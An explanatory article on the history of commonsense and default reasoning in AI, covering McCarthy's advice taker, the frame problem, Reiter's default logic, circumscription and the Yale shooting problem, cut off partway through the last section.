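# Common Sense and Default Reasoning in Artificial Intelligence: The Obstacle of the 1990s and What Became of It

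## What common sense and default reasoning asked of a machine

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly every adult knows about objects, time, people and everyday events but seldom states, such as that a dropped cup falls or that a guest at a birthday party brings a present. Much of it consists of defaults, which are rules that normally hold but allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Default reasoning means drawing a conclusion from a default and withdrawing it when an exception turns up. From the late 1950s to the 1990s, many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers held that a machine would not be intelligent until it had common sense, including default reasoning.

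The programme goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program he called the advice taker. It would store its knowledge as sentences of a formal logic and choose its actions by deducing from them what it should do. Users would improve it by telling it facts, not by rewriting its code. It would also run continuously, working out its possible futures without waiting for a question. Sandewall (2008), in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, ranks this part of the proposal alongside the use of logic.

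### Getting to the airport

McCarthy's worked example was a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program has to conclude that he should walk to his car. To do so, it needs premises that nobody would bother to say aloud: the desk and the car are at home, home and the airport are in the same county, a person can walk within a home and drive within a county, and anything at the desk is also wherever the desk is. McCarthy left out many other premises, such as that the car will start and that the man has his keys.

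When McCarthy presented the paper in December 1958, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel joked that it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In the published *Discussion of the Paper*, he objected that the conclusion did not follow from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper, or the man might cancel his flight. He said the example also ignored the time of departure, the distance and the speed of the car. He asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the handful that mattered to this trip. He thought that making the argument deductively sound would increase its complexity by many orders of magnitude.

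McCarthy answered that he wanted a small case for thinking about the kinds of reasoning involved, not a practical travel planner. He agreed that real problems would need a more complex model, but held that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small case and that solving them there would make the complexity easy to add later. Much of the later history depended on whether he was right.

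The exchange contains two difficulties that are easy to confuse: having the relevant knowledge, and drawing conclusions that may have to be withdrawn. Even a planner who knew everything relevant about cars and airports would be taking a chance, because an earthquake, a meteor strike or a highway accident could stop the man on his way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes this readiness to ignore remote dangers, and to accept the risk of an unpleasant surprise, as a feature of sound commonsense reasoning.

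Understanding a few plain lines can require a lot of knowledge that the text doesn't state. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) discusses an example from a children's story that Eugene Charniak studied in his 1972 thesis. Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party. She wonders whether he would like a kite, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most young readers understand that Jane wants money to buy Jack a present and has none, although the words "money" and "present" never appear in the story. A friend then tells Jane that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Readers see at once that "it" means the new kite, which Jane has not yet bought.

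A program cannot get this knowledge simply by storing every fact separately. McCarthy had made this point to Bar-Hillel. Nobody remembers a sentence for every pair of places in the county saying that one can drive from one to the other, he argued, so it would be cheating to let the machine start with such sentences. It has to derive them from more general knowledge, which nobody could describe in detail. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wrote that the first task was to define even a naive, commonsense view of the world precisely enough to program, and that this was very difficult. Minsky disagreed with them about logic, but he too wrote that researchers still knew far too little about the contents and structure of commonsense knowledge.

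### Why classical logic cannot take a conclusion back

Classical logic has no way to withdraw a conclusion when a premise is added. If a set of sentences T implies a sentence B, then T together with any sentence A also implies B. Logicians call such a consequence relation monotonic. McCarthy explains the reason in *Circumscription* (1980). Each step in a proof is a premise, an axiom, or a sentence that follows from earlier steps by a rule. Adding a premise removes none of these steps, so the old proof still stands. This suits mathematics, where a theorem should not lapse when somebody adds an axiom.

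Everyday reasoning often violates the property. Suppose T contains "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". It follows that Tweety flies. Suppose we then add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly. A person easily drops the earlier conclusion, but a program that reasons in classical logic cannot. It can now prove both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not, and since everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, it can prove any sentence.

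The rule "all birds fly" leads to a contradiction at the first exception. If the rule is changed to "all birds except penguins fly", the program can no longer conclude that Tweety flies just from "Tweety is a bird". It must also prove that Tweety is not a penguin, which it has not been told. Ostriches, broken wings and newly hatched chicks each add another exception to rule out, so the more careful rule hardly ever yields a conclusion.

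In non-monotonic reasoning, a new fact can remove a conclusion already drawn. McCarthy illustrated the need for it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagined a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter. When shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak. The wording of the puzzle excludes none of this, but people assume that what the puzzle does not mention is not there. They must also be able to give up that assumption. Adding that there is a bridge upstream and that the boat leaks contradicts nothing in the original text, yet the intended solution no longer holds.

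### Three problems about actions

McCarthy wanted programs that plan, which requires reasoning about what will be true after an action. In planning, the general difficulty split into three more specific problems, all concerning fluents. Fluents are what logicians call facts that can change over time, such as whether a door is open.

The *frame problem* is how to say what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. McCarthy and Hayes encountered it while trying to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation with the person at the other end. Their premises were that the caller has a telephone and the book, that the book lists the number, and that the other person is at home. The conclusion did not follow, because these premises did not guarantee that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number,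 or that the other person was still at home. They added a premise guaranteeing both, which they admitted was ad hoc. They noted that with n actions and m fluents (conditions that can change), one might have to write mn such premises. For 20 actions and 50 fluents, that makes 1,000 premises, nearly all stating that an action leaves a fluent unchanged.

The difficulty of the frame problem is solving it economically, more than solving it at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can be solved in monotonic logic by writing out the axioms, even for quite complex domains. Some philosophers later used the name much more broadly, for the question of how a mind finds what is relevant without examining everything it knows. This broader problem is close to Bar-Hillel's earlier question about the millions of facts, and writing out more axioms does not answer it.

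The *qualification problem* is how to state the conditions under which an action works when one cannot list every possible obstacle. In the telephone example, dialling the listed number leads to a conversation unless someone has torn out the page or inked over the number, the telephone company printed it wrongly, the system is out of order, or the other person has suddenly fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes could add a condition to exclude any one of these obstacles, but they could always think of more, so excluding each separately was impractical. A default helps because a programmer can state that calls normally succeed and add exceptions as they come to light, without rewriting the rule.

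The *ramification problem* is how to account for an action's indirect effects without listing each one. In Thielscher's example from *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* (1995), flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and a light bulb comes on because of a general law about the circuit. The easiest answer to the frame problem is to assume that anything an action's description does not mention stays as it was, but a program that does this will wrongly conclude that the bulb stays dark.

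A program cannot work out the effects of an action from the law of the circuit alone. In Thielscher's example, a light has two switches and is on exactly when both are in the same position. The switches are in different positions and the light is off when someone flips one of them. The law would now hold again if either the light came on or the other switch moved by itself. These changes are equally small, and nothing in the form of the law favours the sensible one. The program also needs the common-sense knowledge that switches affect lights and not other switches.

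### Minsky's challenge and the response to it

As a remedy, McCarthy and Hayes suggested in 1969 adding operators for "normally", "consistent" and "probably" to the logic, so that a program could conclude that a call would probably succeed unless it knew of something that would prevent it. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless. Planner, a programming language that Carl Hewitt designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), acquired an operator called THNOT, which succeeded exactly when an attempt to prove something failed. In *Who did what in non-monotonic reasoning*, McCarthy (1984) lists THNOT among the earliest uses of such reasoning in AI. He remarks that it had no definite semantics, meaning that it worked but nobody had defined which conclusions it should give.

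From about 1970 to 1975, researchers openly disputed whether logic was the right tool at all. Sandewall, who worked in the field at the time, recalls that opponents, including Hewitt and Marvin Minsky of MIT, found logic too inexpressive, too slow and too unlike human thinking. Minsky's 1974 paper became the best-known statement of the case. He proposed storing knowledge in large structures that he called frames. Despite the name, these are not the subject of the frame problem. A frame represents a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, and its slots are already filled with default values, such as cake, balloons and a present that someone has bought and wrapped. The values are only loosely attached, so better information can displace them, which allows default reasoning without logical axioms.

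In an appendix Minsky explained why he thought the logical approach would keep failing. One cannot tell a program to cross the road only when it has proved that no car is coming, because there will usually be no such proof. Worse, each axiom added to a logical system permits new conclusions and cannot rule any out. A system with enough axioms to deduce what its builders need will also deduce far too many conclusions they don't need, and axioms about relevance merely add "annoying statements about their irrelevance". For example, one would like to say that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C, but a few dozen applications of that rule put everything near everything else. Bar-Hillel had made the same complaint about the relation "at" in the airport example sixteen years earlier. Minsky went further and doubted that consistency, which logicians prized, was even desirable in a developing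 intelligence.

Some of these objections apply to more than logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, building large bodies of knowledge, reasoning with them efficiently and revising beliefs are problems for any research programme, including Minsky's. Minsky himself conceded that he often proposed representations without specifying the processes that would use them. His objection to monotonicity did apply specifically to logic, but logicians responded by setting out to build logics without monotonicity, which Minsky can hardly have wanted.

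Three such logics appeared in a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in April 1980: McCarthy's circumscription, Raymond Reiter's default logic, and a system by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. Knowledge representation grew into a subfield during the 1980s, with regular conferences from 1989. Many had expected the new logics to provide a general and efficient way of reasoning under uncertainty, but by the end of the decade numerical probability was clearly preferable for many applications.

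Common sense remained an unsolved problem. Thomason, in *Remarks on “Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense,” by John McCarthy*, recounts that McCarthy restated his programme in 1989 and explained why he had thought since 1959 that common sense was fundamental to human-level AI. From the opposing camp, Minsky (1991), in *Logical vs. Analogical*, wrote that the standard methods of AI had produced many successful applications in technical, specialized areas but had done less well on commonsense problems. Minsky's claim is milder, since he reported that common sense lagged behind without ranking it above every other problem.

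### The positions

Logicists, led by McCarthy, hold that common sense should be written in a formal logic from which a program can draw conclusions, and that the logic should let exceptions override defaults. Researchers who build knowledge bases by hand, as Douglas Lenat did in the Cyc project, think that programs mainly lack knowledge and that people will have to enter it. Advocates of probability argue that a default such as "birds fly" is a claim about what is likely, so a program should calculate with probabilities. Critics of formalizing common sense deny that human common sense consists of explicit facts and rules, and expect any list of axioms to miss it. Researchers who train programs, including recent language models, on data hold that a machine can learn from very large amounts of text what nobody managed to write down as rules.

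## The case for writing common sense in logic

Logicists argued first that a fact written in logic can serve many uses. In *The Naive Physics Perplex*, Davis (1998) describes a gardener who protects a delicate plant from the wind by driving a stake into the ground beside it and tying the stem to the stake with string. Anyone who understands this can also work out what would happen if the string went round the plant but not the stake, if the gardener used a cobweb instead of string, or if the stake were itself made of string. A programmer could prepare answers to a few such questions, but there are too many variations to cover them all. Davis contrasts this task with a compiler's, which always runs in one direction and from complete information. A commonsense reasoner has to work in many directions from whatever it happens to know, so its facts need a form that does not fix their use in advance.

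In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), McCarthy described the long-term goal as a general-purpose database of commonsense facts that later programs would use, ideally without their programmers needing to know how it expressed those facts. Experience with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as diagnosis, gave the idea some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earliest expert systems consisted entirely of procedural rules, while later ones kept their background knowledge in a separate component. This separation made the later systems easier to develop and modify, and let them explain their conclusions.

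A second argument was that logic gives each sentence an exact meaning. The semantics of a logic determines the situations in which a sentence is true, and therefore what follows from it, regardless of which program uses it. Planner's THNOT operator had no such semantics. Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969, cared more about semantics than about logical notation. As Davis reads Hayes's 1977 defence of logic, Hayes required only that a representation have a well-defined semantics, which many of the alternatives at the time lacked.

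The boldest argument was that nobody can build a program to do a kind of reasoning unless someone can specify that reasoning. McCarthy held that a logical account of a problem was necessary even if the finished program never proved a theorem. Davis compares this to the way a programming language's semantics determines what a compiler must do, even though the compiler need not contain any of the semantic formulas. STRIPS-style planners, for example, describe each action by what it requires and what it changes. One can translate these descriptions into a logical theory and prove in it that every plan the planners produce is correct.

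The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls McCarthy's claim controversial because machine learning produces systems with no discernible relation to a logical description. This objection applies more strongly to some of the three arguments than to others. A system that acquired common sense without a specification would show that one isn't necessary, but a specification could still be useful as a standard for judging whether the system's conclusions were right.

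### One large theory or many small ones

In 1978 Hayes turned these arguments into a plan, the *Naive Physics Manifesto*. He proposed writing down, in one formal framework, everything that ordinary people know about the physical world. The theory would cover the whole range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail. It would also be dense, with many facts about each concept, because a concept that occurs in only one or two axioms could mean almost anything.

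Hayes wanted no program until the theory was largely complete. He warned that a working program makes it easy to believe its representation is correct. He also warned that programmers make the representation worse through small compromises to get the program to run in a reasonable time. He thought it substantially true, though not obvious, that one could separate what a program knows from how it uses that knowledge. Drew McDermott, until then a logicist himself, attacked this assumption in 1987.

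Hayes proposed dividing the work by "clusters" of closely connected concepts, such as support, liquids, or inside and outside. A committee would give each member a cluster and meet from time to time to fit the results together. Hayes wrote that researchers would know they had found a real cluster when "assertions suggest themselves faster than one can write them down". Davis, who spent years on this kind of work, admitted that this had never happened to him.

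Twenty years later, Davis reported that researchers had admired the manifesto but hardly followed it. The committee never met. Davis could think of no more than a dozen people who had done the kind of work Hayes wanted, and on a strict reading only two papers fitted the programme, both by Hayes. One reason was that the project was enormous and people had other things to do. But Davis also thought that anyone who tried it would soon get stuck, because nobody could tell what belonged in naive physics. Hayes told Davis that he had once argued for two hours about whether a picture on the wall counts as being in the room.

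Davis gave several reasons for the difficulty. "Belief" may mean what a person says spontaneously, what they would agree to when asked, or what best explains their actions. The easiest people to ask are the researchers, but their education has altered their intuitions. Much physical knowledge is spatial and hard to express in ordinary language. Everyone has some grasp of why the shape of a screw matters, but few could explain it without technical vocabulary. The right level of generality is also unclear. A child may learn that rolling dough thinner gives more cookies. One can write that down directly or derive it from the facts that rolling doesn't change the dough's volume and that volume is area times average thickness. The general version also explains why a can of paint covers a small wall more thickly than a large one, but it sounds less like naive physics.

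Davis therefore preferred to work on microworlds, which are small, well-defined ranges of physical behaviour such as the cutting of solid objects. The aim is to justify the conclusions people agree on rather than to record what they believe. A researcher picks a microworld, collects correct and obvious inferences in it, and builds a mathematical model in which they hold. The researcher then writes programs, and later broadens the theories and merges them. Since only the conclusions have to be commonsensical, the model can use Euclidean geometry and the real numbers. It can also keep useful approximations, such as the belief that moving objects stop unless something pushes them, but it leaves out plain errors, such as the belief that a ball leaving a circular track will keep going in a circle.

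Davis's own theory of cutting, which was sophisticated for its time, shows the drawback of working in microworlds. It treats a blade as if it annihilated the material it passes through. It can predict the shapes of the resulting pieces from the motions of the objects, but it contains no forces, so it cannot represent why a blade should be sharp or why people saw back and forth. The staked plant involves wind, soil, string and a flexible stem at once, so no single microworld of this kind covers it. Davis wrote in 1998 that nobody knew how to automate such inferences, or even how to represent the knowledge they require, and he did not expect this to change soon. Working on small theories made progress possible, but it postponed merging them, which the argument from reuse depended on.

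### What a default is for

Either project would need rules with exceptions. Before choosing a logic for them, one has to ask what sort of claim "birds fly" is. McCarthy listed seven uses of non-monotonic reasoning, several of which don't depend on how many birds fly. One is as a convention of communication. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains about the cost of an unnecessary top, a judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned that the bird couldn't fly. The convention would still work, though less efficiently, if most caged birds were flightless. Another use is to express a policy, such as that the meeting is on Wednesday unless someone explicitly decides otherwise.

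McCarthy had no objection to probabilities where the numbers were available, but in his 1980 paper on circumscription he argued that they come too late in the reasoning process. Someone who hears the missionaries and cannibals puzzle first thinks of the normal situation, without bridges or sea monsters, and usually never lists the alternatives that would need probabilities. A reasoner therefore needs a way to get from the stated facts to the normal situation, regardless of what it knows about probabilities.

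### Reiter's default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. Classical logic stays as it is, but the reasoner gets additional rules of inference of the form

A : B / C

Here A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the conclusion. A reasoner who believes A, and for whom B is consistent with everything else believed, may conclude C. The default for birds is

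bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

so that anything known to be a bird flies, provided that its flying contradicts nothing. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, gives the example of German football organisers, who schedule a match on the assumption that there will be no snow in the stadium and cancel it if snow falls.

The hard part is deciding what B has to be consistent with. Suppose that Greens normally dislike cars, that members of an automobile club normally like them, and that someone is both a Green and a member. Each conclusion is consistent with these starting facts, so a program that checked only the facts would draw both and contradict itself. It has to check each conclusion against its final beliefs, including those it reached by default. Mott points out in *Default non-monotonic logic* that this looks circular, because what the program may conclude depends on what it cannot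 prove, and what it can prove depends on what it has concluded.

Reiter's way out was to guess the final set of beliefs and then check the guess. A default theory has a set W of facts and a set D of defaults. For any guess S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set of sentences that meets three conditions, which Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give as follows:

- Γ(S) contains all the facts in W.
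- Γ(S) contains everything that follows from it in classical logic.
- If D contains a default A : B / C, A is in Γ(S), and ¬B ("not B") is not in S, then Γ(S) contains C.

An extension is a set E for which Γ(E) = E. This means that a reasoner who tests for consistency against E will derive exactly E from the facts and defaults.

The definition has to exclude beliefs that nothing supports. Suppose Australians normally drink beer, and all we know about someone is that she is Australian. A reasoner might start by believing, for no reason, that she does not drink beer. That belief blocks the default, so the resulting set of beliefs is consistent, and no rule requires adding anything to it. But the set fails Reiter's test because, with the default blocked, Γ returns only what follows from the fact that she is Australian, which does not include the belief that she does not drink beer.

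In Tweety's case, the facts are that Tweety is a bird, that every penguin is a bird and that no penguin flies, and the only default is that birds fly. Reiter proved that every extension consists of the logical consequences of the facts together with the conclusions of some of the defaults. There are therefore two candidate extensions, one with "Tweety flies" and one without.

The first candidate leaves out "Tweety flies". It contains "Tweety is a bird" and does not contain "Tweety does not fly", so the default applies and Γ adds "Tweety flies". The result differs from the candidate, which is therefore not an extension. The second candidate includes "Tweety flies". The default applies again and Γ returns the same set, so this is the only extension. It also contains "Tweety is not a penguin", because penguins do not fly, so the program rules out the exception without being told to.

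If we add that Tweety is a penguin, the facts alone imply that Tweety does not fly. The candidate with "Tweety flies" is now contradictory, so it contains every sentence, including "Tweety does not fly", which blocks the default. Γ therefore returns only the consequences of the facts, and the candidate fails. The candidate without "Tweety flies" also blocks the default, but Γ returns it unchanged. The only extension now contains "Tweety does not fly", and we did not have to edit any rules.

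Some default theories have no extension. If the only default allows a reasoner to conclude ¬a whenever a is consistent, applying it contradicts its own justification, but not applying it leaves an applicable default unused. Reiter showed that this cannot happen if every default is *normal*, meaning that its justification and conclusion are the same, as in the rule for birds. Antoniou also describes a way to find extensions without guessing. The reasoner applies defaults one at a time, records what each assumes, and abandons any sequence in which a later conclusion contradicts an earlier assumption. A sequence that continues without contradiction until no more defaults apply yields an extension.

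### Circumscription

McCarthy left the rules of inference unchanged and added a premise that makes a chosen predicate apply to as few things as the facts allow. If the facts are that a, b and c are blocks, circumscribing "block" yields the conclusion that there are no other blocks. If someone then adds the fact that d is a block, that conclusion no longer follows.

To handle defaults, McCarthy introduced a predicate ab, for "abnormal". The rule for birds becomes

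bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x)

which means that a bird flies unless it is abnormal. Let A(ab, Q) stand for everything the program knows, where Q is the list of other predicates, such as "flies", that may change while it minimises abnormality. In slightly simplified notation, the circumscription is

A(ab, Q) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀Q′ [ A(ab′, Q′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → ab(x)) → ∀x (ab(x) → ab′(x)) ]

The first part repeats the known facts. The rest compares ab with every possible alternative, ab′. If ab′ also fits the facts, and everything abnormal under ab′ is abnormal under ab, then the two must be identical. So no alternative can fit the facts with strictly fewer abnormal things.

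The facts about Tweety are the same as before, except that the new rule for birds replaces the default. "Abnormal", "flies" and "penguin" may vary, while "bird" stays fixed. All the facts hold in a rival where nothing is abnormal, there are no penguins, and exactly the birds fly. Since nothing is abnormal under this rival, the formula implies that nothing is abnormal under ab either. Tweety is therefore a normal bird, and so flies. (In a similar proof, McCarthy chose who the fliers should be by what he called "wishful thinking".) If we then add that Tweety is a penguin, the rival no longer fits, because Tweety cannot fly and must be an abnormal bird, so we can no longer conclude that Tweety flies.

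The result depends on which predicates may vary. If "penguin" had stayed fixed, the program could have concluded only that Tweety flies unless Tweety is a penguin. Letting it vary allows the program to conclude that Tweety flies, but also that there are no penguins anywhere. McCarthy noticed the same unwanted result with ostriches and suggested that it might help to let only the ostriches present in the situation vary. Someone also has to tell the program what to minimise. McCarthy proposed keeping such instructions in a separate "policy" database, but admitted that this was "somewhat unsatisfactory" because he wanted to put all the knowledge into ordinary sentences.

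A single predicate for abnormality is also too coarse, because every object is abnormal in some way and a bird that cannot fly still has feathers. McCarthy therefore applied ab to separate aspects of an object, so that a bird could be abnormal in respect of flying and normal otherwise. He called it a blemish that these aspects were so unintuitive, but they let him use the same method on the frame problem. An object keeps its location after an event unless it is abnormal in that respect, as it is when the event moves it. One rule about location and another about colour replace a long list of things that stay the same. However, Steve Hanks and McDermott soon found a simple story, the Yale shooting problem, in which minimising abnormality fails to give the expected answer.

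McCarthy acknowledged that circumscription and default logic give the same results in simple cases. He preferred circumscription because it works entirely within logic. Default logic requires a program to establish that a set of sentences is consistent, and in 1984 he knew of no program that could do so by finding a model of them. His own proof about birds and ostriches had gone through an interactive theorem prover, but someone first had to find the right rival predicate to substitute into the formula. In the cases he had examined, this was the same task as finding a model, so circumscription did not avoid the difficulty.

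### Reasoning about one's own beliefs

McDermott and Jon Doyle put the consistency test inside the sentences. Their logic has an operator M, where Mp means that it is consistent to assume p. The rule for birds becomes

bird(x) ∧ M flies(x) → flies(x)

A special rule of inference then lets the program conclude Mp whenever p is consistent with what it has already concluded. This rule is circular in the same way as default logic, and the solution is again to look for a set of beliefs that reproduces itself. Mott finds the two systems quite similar but considers this one more complicated.

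Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic (1985) replaces consistency with belief. Writing L for "I believe", one can express the rule as

L bird(x) ∧ ¬L ¬flies(x) → flies(x)

so that if I believe that something is a bird and do not believe that it cannot fly, then it flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains Moore's idea with somebody who concludes that he has no sister, on the grounds that if he had one he would know. This is not a guess about the typical person, since plenty of people have sisters. It depends on a premise about how complete his own knowledge is, and it collapses if he discovers a sister after all. Default logic and circumscription do not by themselves distinguish this kind of inference from a generalisation about birds.

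### Nixon, and what to do with two answers

Tweety's theory had one extension. Reiter's best-known example has two. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The defaults are

- quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)
- republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

There are four candidates, since an extension might include the conclusion of either default, both or neither. The candidate with neither conclusion fails because both defaults apply and Γ adds both conclusions. The candidate with both fails because it is contradictory, so both defaults are blocked and Γ returns only the facts. If the candidate includes only "Nixon is a pacifist", the default for Quakers applies, the one for Republicans does not, and Γ returns the same set, so the candidate is an extension. The candidate with only "Nixon is not a pacifist"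 succeeds in the same way. Nixon is a typical Quaker and an untypical Republican in the first extension, and the reverse in the second.

A cautious (or sceptical) reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A bold (or credulous) reasoner accepts what holds in at least one extension, so it may conclude either that he is or that he isn't. Circumscription is cautious in this case. McCarthy showed that it implies only that Nixon is abnormal as a Quaker or abnormal as a Republican, which leaves his pacifism open. He remarked that one would know just as little without circumscription, and that the point was to avoid a contradiction.

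Cautious inference can nevertheless be informative. In another of Reiter's examples, people normally live in the same city as their spouse and in the same city as their employer. One man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. The defaults conflict, but a cautious reasoner can still conclude that he lives in one of the two cities. McCarthy was not entirely satisfied with this, because once we know that at least one of the rules has failed for this man, it becomes more likely that both have, and he may well live somewhere else. Drawing that conclusion would require more facts and a kind of reasoning that McCarthy did not know how to formalise.

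The better policy depends on the task. Caution is sensible when deciding whether to believe something about Nixon. Brewka and colleagues note that in planning or diagnosis, the extensions themselves are of interest because each represents a different solution. The intersection of two good plans would usually not be a workable plan.

### Penguins, and why the specific rule does not win

In Tweety's case it was a fact that no penguin flies. We might weaken this to a default, that penguins normally do not fly, because somebody can always think of an exception. In the lecture notes *Nonmonotonic Logics*, Morgenstern (1999) imagines Daedalus penguins, which fly because they have tied on wings, and Icarus penguins, which have also tied on wings but come too close to the sun.

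The defaults are now

- bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)
- penguin(x) : ¬flies(x) / ¬flies(x)

and the facts are that Tweety is a penguin and that all penguins are birds. Both prerequisites hold, and each conclusion blocks the other default. The calculation is the same as for Nixon, and there are again two extensions, one of which has a flying penguin. People see a difference at once. Quakers and Republicans merely overlap, whereas every penguin is a bird, so the rule about penguins is more specific and ought to win. Reiter's definition takes no account of this, and the logicians had to add the preference by other means.

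The most direct repair writes the exception into the general default:

bird(x) : flies(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x) / flies(x)

Once the program knows that Tweety is a penguin, the justification fails, and only the extension in which Tweety does not fly remains. The condition goes in the justification rather than the prerequisite so that the program can assume it without having to prove it. The same device stops unwanted chains of defaults. High school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed, but the program should not conclude from this that a dropout is employed. Antoniou blocks this conclusion by applying the rule about adults only when it is consistent to assume that the person is not a dropout.

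The repaired default is not normal, so Reiter's guarantee of at least one extension no longer applies. Whoever adds ostriches or emus to the database also has to change the rule about birds. That weakens the logicists' original argument from reuse, since "birds fly" is no longer a fact that someone can state once and never revise.

Circumscription lets a writer add exceptions without revising the general rule. McCarthy gave the rule about birds its own aspect of abnormality and then added a separate axiom that penguins are abnormal in that aspect. This axiom only prevents the program from using the rule about birds to show that penguins can fly. It does not imply that they cannot, so a further axiom states that penguins normally cannot fly. Each new kind of flightless bird requires two axioms. Exceptions to exceptions, like the Daedalus and Icarus penguins, require a new aspect of abnormality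 at every level.

McCarthy had hoped that a simple version of this scheme would be enough for common sense, but shortly before the paper was due he found a case that it could not handle. Things in general do not fly unless they are abnormal in a first aspect, and birds are abnormal in it. Suppose we add that canaries fly unless they are abnormal in another aspect, and that Tweety is a canary. Because no axiom states that canaries are abnormal in the first aspect, or even that they are birds, the program can treat Tweety either as an abnormal thing that flies or as an abnormal canary that does not, and the axioms do not favor either interpretation. A person would choose the first without noticing that an axiom was missing.

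McCarthy favoured giving some abnormalities priority over others. In the penguin example, the program would first make as few penguins as possible abnormal as penguins, and then, among the remaining possibilities, make as few things as possible abnormal as birds. Tweety the penguin must be abnormal in one of these ways, and because the program avoids abnormal penguins first, it makes Tweety an abnormal bird that does not fly. This also handles the canary, and McCarthy hoped it would prove the most natural and powerful form of circumscription. But someone has to supply the priorities, and he had not yet found a general way to state them among the axioms of a commonsense database.

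Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, tried to compute the preference from the rules themselves by checking what each explanation would still support if we knew less. If we knew only that Tweety was a bird, only the rule about birds would give an answer. If we knew only that Tweety was a penguin, both rules would apply, because penguins are birds. The rule about penguins is more specific because it applies only where the rule about birds does too, so the program prefers its conclusion. (Poole's own example was an emu called Edna.) In the case of the Quaker and Republican, neither rule is more specific, so the test correctly leaves the matter undecided.

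This restores much of what the other repairs lost, because one can add general or specific rules without changing the existing ones or even knowing that exceptions exist. But the writer has to separate facts that are necessarily true in the domain, such as that penguins are birds, from those that merely happen to be true, such as that Tweety is a penguin. The program also needs extra proofs to compare explanations, in addition to a consistency test that no algorithm can perform in every case. Poole found an example in which several conflicts combined and the method gave a seemingly unintuitive answer. Specificity also doesn't decide every conflict between defaults. Poole expected the best explanation to depend on the domain, and noted that the most general theory that fits the observations would be best for a system that learns from them.

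## Whether the default logics worked, and what they came to be used for

Most examples in the early papers on circumscription and default logic are about birds, Quakers and members of automobile clubs, and involve no change over time. But McCarthy wanted the logics for planning, and expected circumscription to solve the frame problem. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Hanks and McDermott pointed out that hardly anyone had checked whether it did. Logicians were proving theorems about the systems, while researchers working on stories, conversation and time wrote default rules by intuition and hoped that the logic would eventually support them. Hanks and McDermott tested three logics, including the one McDermott had helped to invent, on a story so simple that everyone agrees how it ends.

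### A gun that unloads itself

Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Call the initial situation S0, the situation after loading S1, the one after waiting S2, and the one after the shot S3. The story needs four axioms:

1. The person is alive in S0.
2. Whenever someone loads the gun, it is loaded afterwards.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to his staying alive.
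4. A fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event in that situation.

The fourth axiom is McCarthy's treatment of the frame problem. No axiom mentions waiting, so waiting ought to leave everything as it was. In classical logic the axioms imply that the person is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1, but they imply nothing about S2 or S3. To draw conclusions about those situations, a program has to assume that as little as possible is abnormal.

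If nothing were abnormal, the gun would stay loaded during the wait, but the third axiom would then make the shot abnormal. Every model of the axioms (every way of making them all true) therefore contains at least one abnormality, and a model with exactly one is minimal.

Working forwards through the story gives the expected model. If loading the gun is normal with respect to the person's being alive, he is alive in S1. The gun is loaded in S1 by the second axiom. If waiting is normal with respect to both facts, he is still alive and the gun is still loaded in S2. By the third axiom, he is dead in S3. Only his being alive fails to persist.

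Working backwards gives a different model. It starts from the assumption that the shot is normal with respect to the person's being alive. The third axiom then implies that the gun is not loaded in S2, since otherwise the shot would be abnormal. But the gun is loaded in S1, so by the fourth axiom the wait is abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. Everything else can be normal. In this model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, though nobody unloads it, and the person is still alive in S3.

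Circumscription rejects a model only if another model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. The expected model has one abnormality, about the person and the shot, and the other model has one about the gun and the wait. Neither set contains the other, so both models are minimal. Counting abnormalities would also give a tie. Circumscription implies only what holds in both models, so it leaves open whether the person is alive or dead after the shot. Leaving the question open seemed reasonable for Nixon's pacifism, because nobody could tell the answer from the facts given, but here everyone can tell that the person is dead.

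Default logic fails in the same way. Hanks and McDermott kept the four axioms and replaced circumscription with a single normal default,

: ¬ab(f, e, s) / ¬ab(f, e, s)

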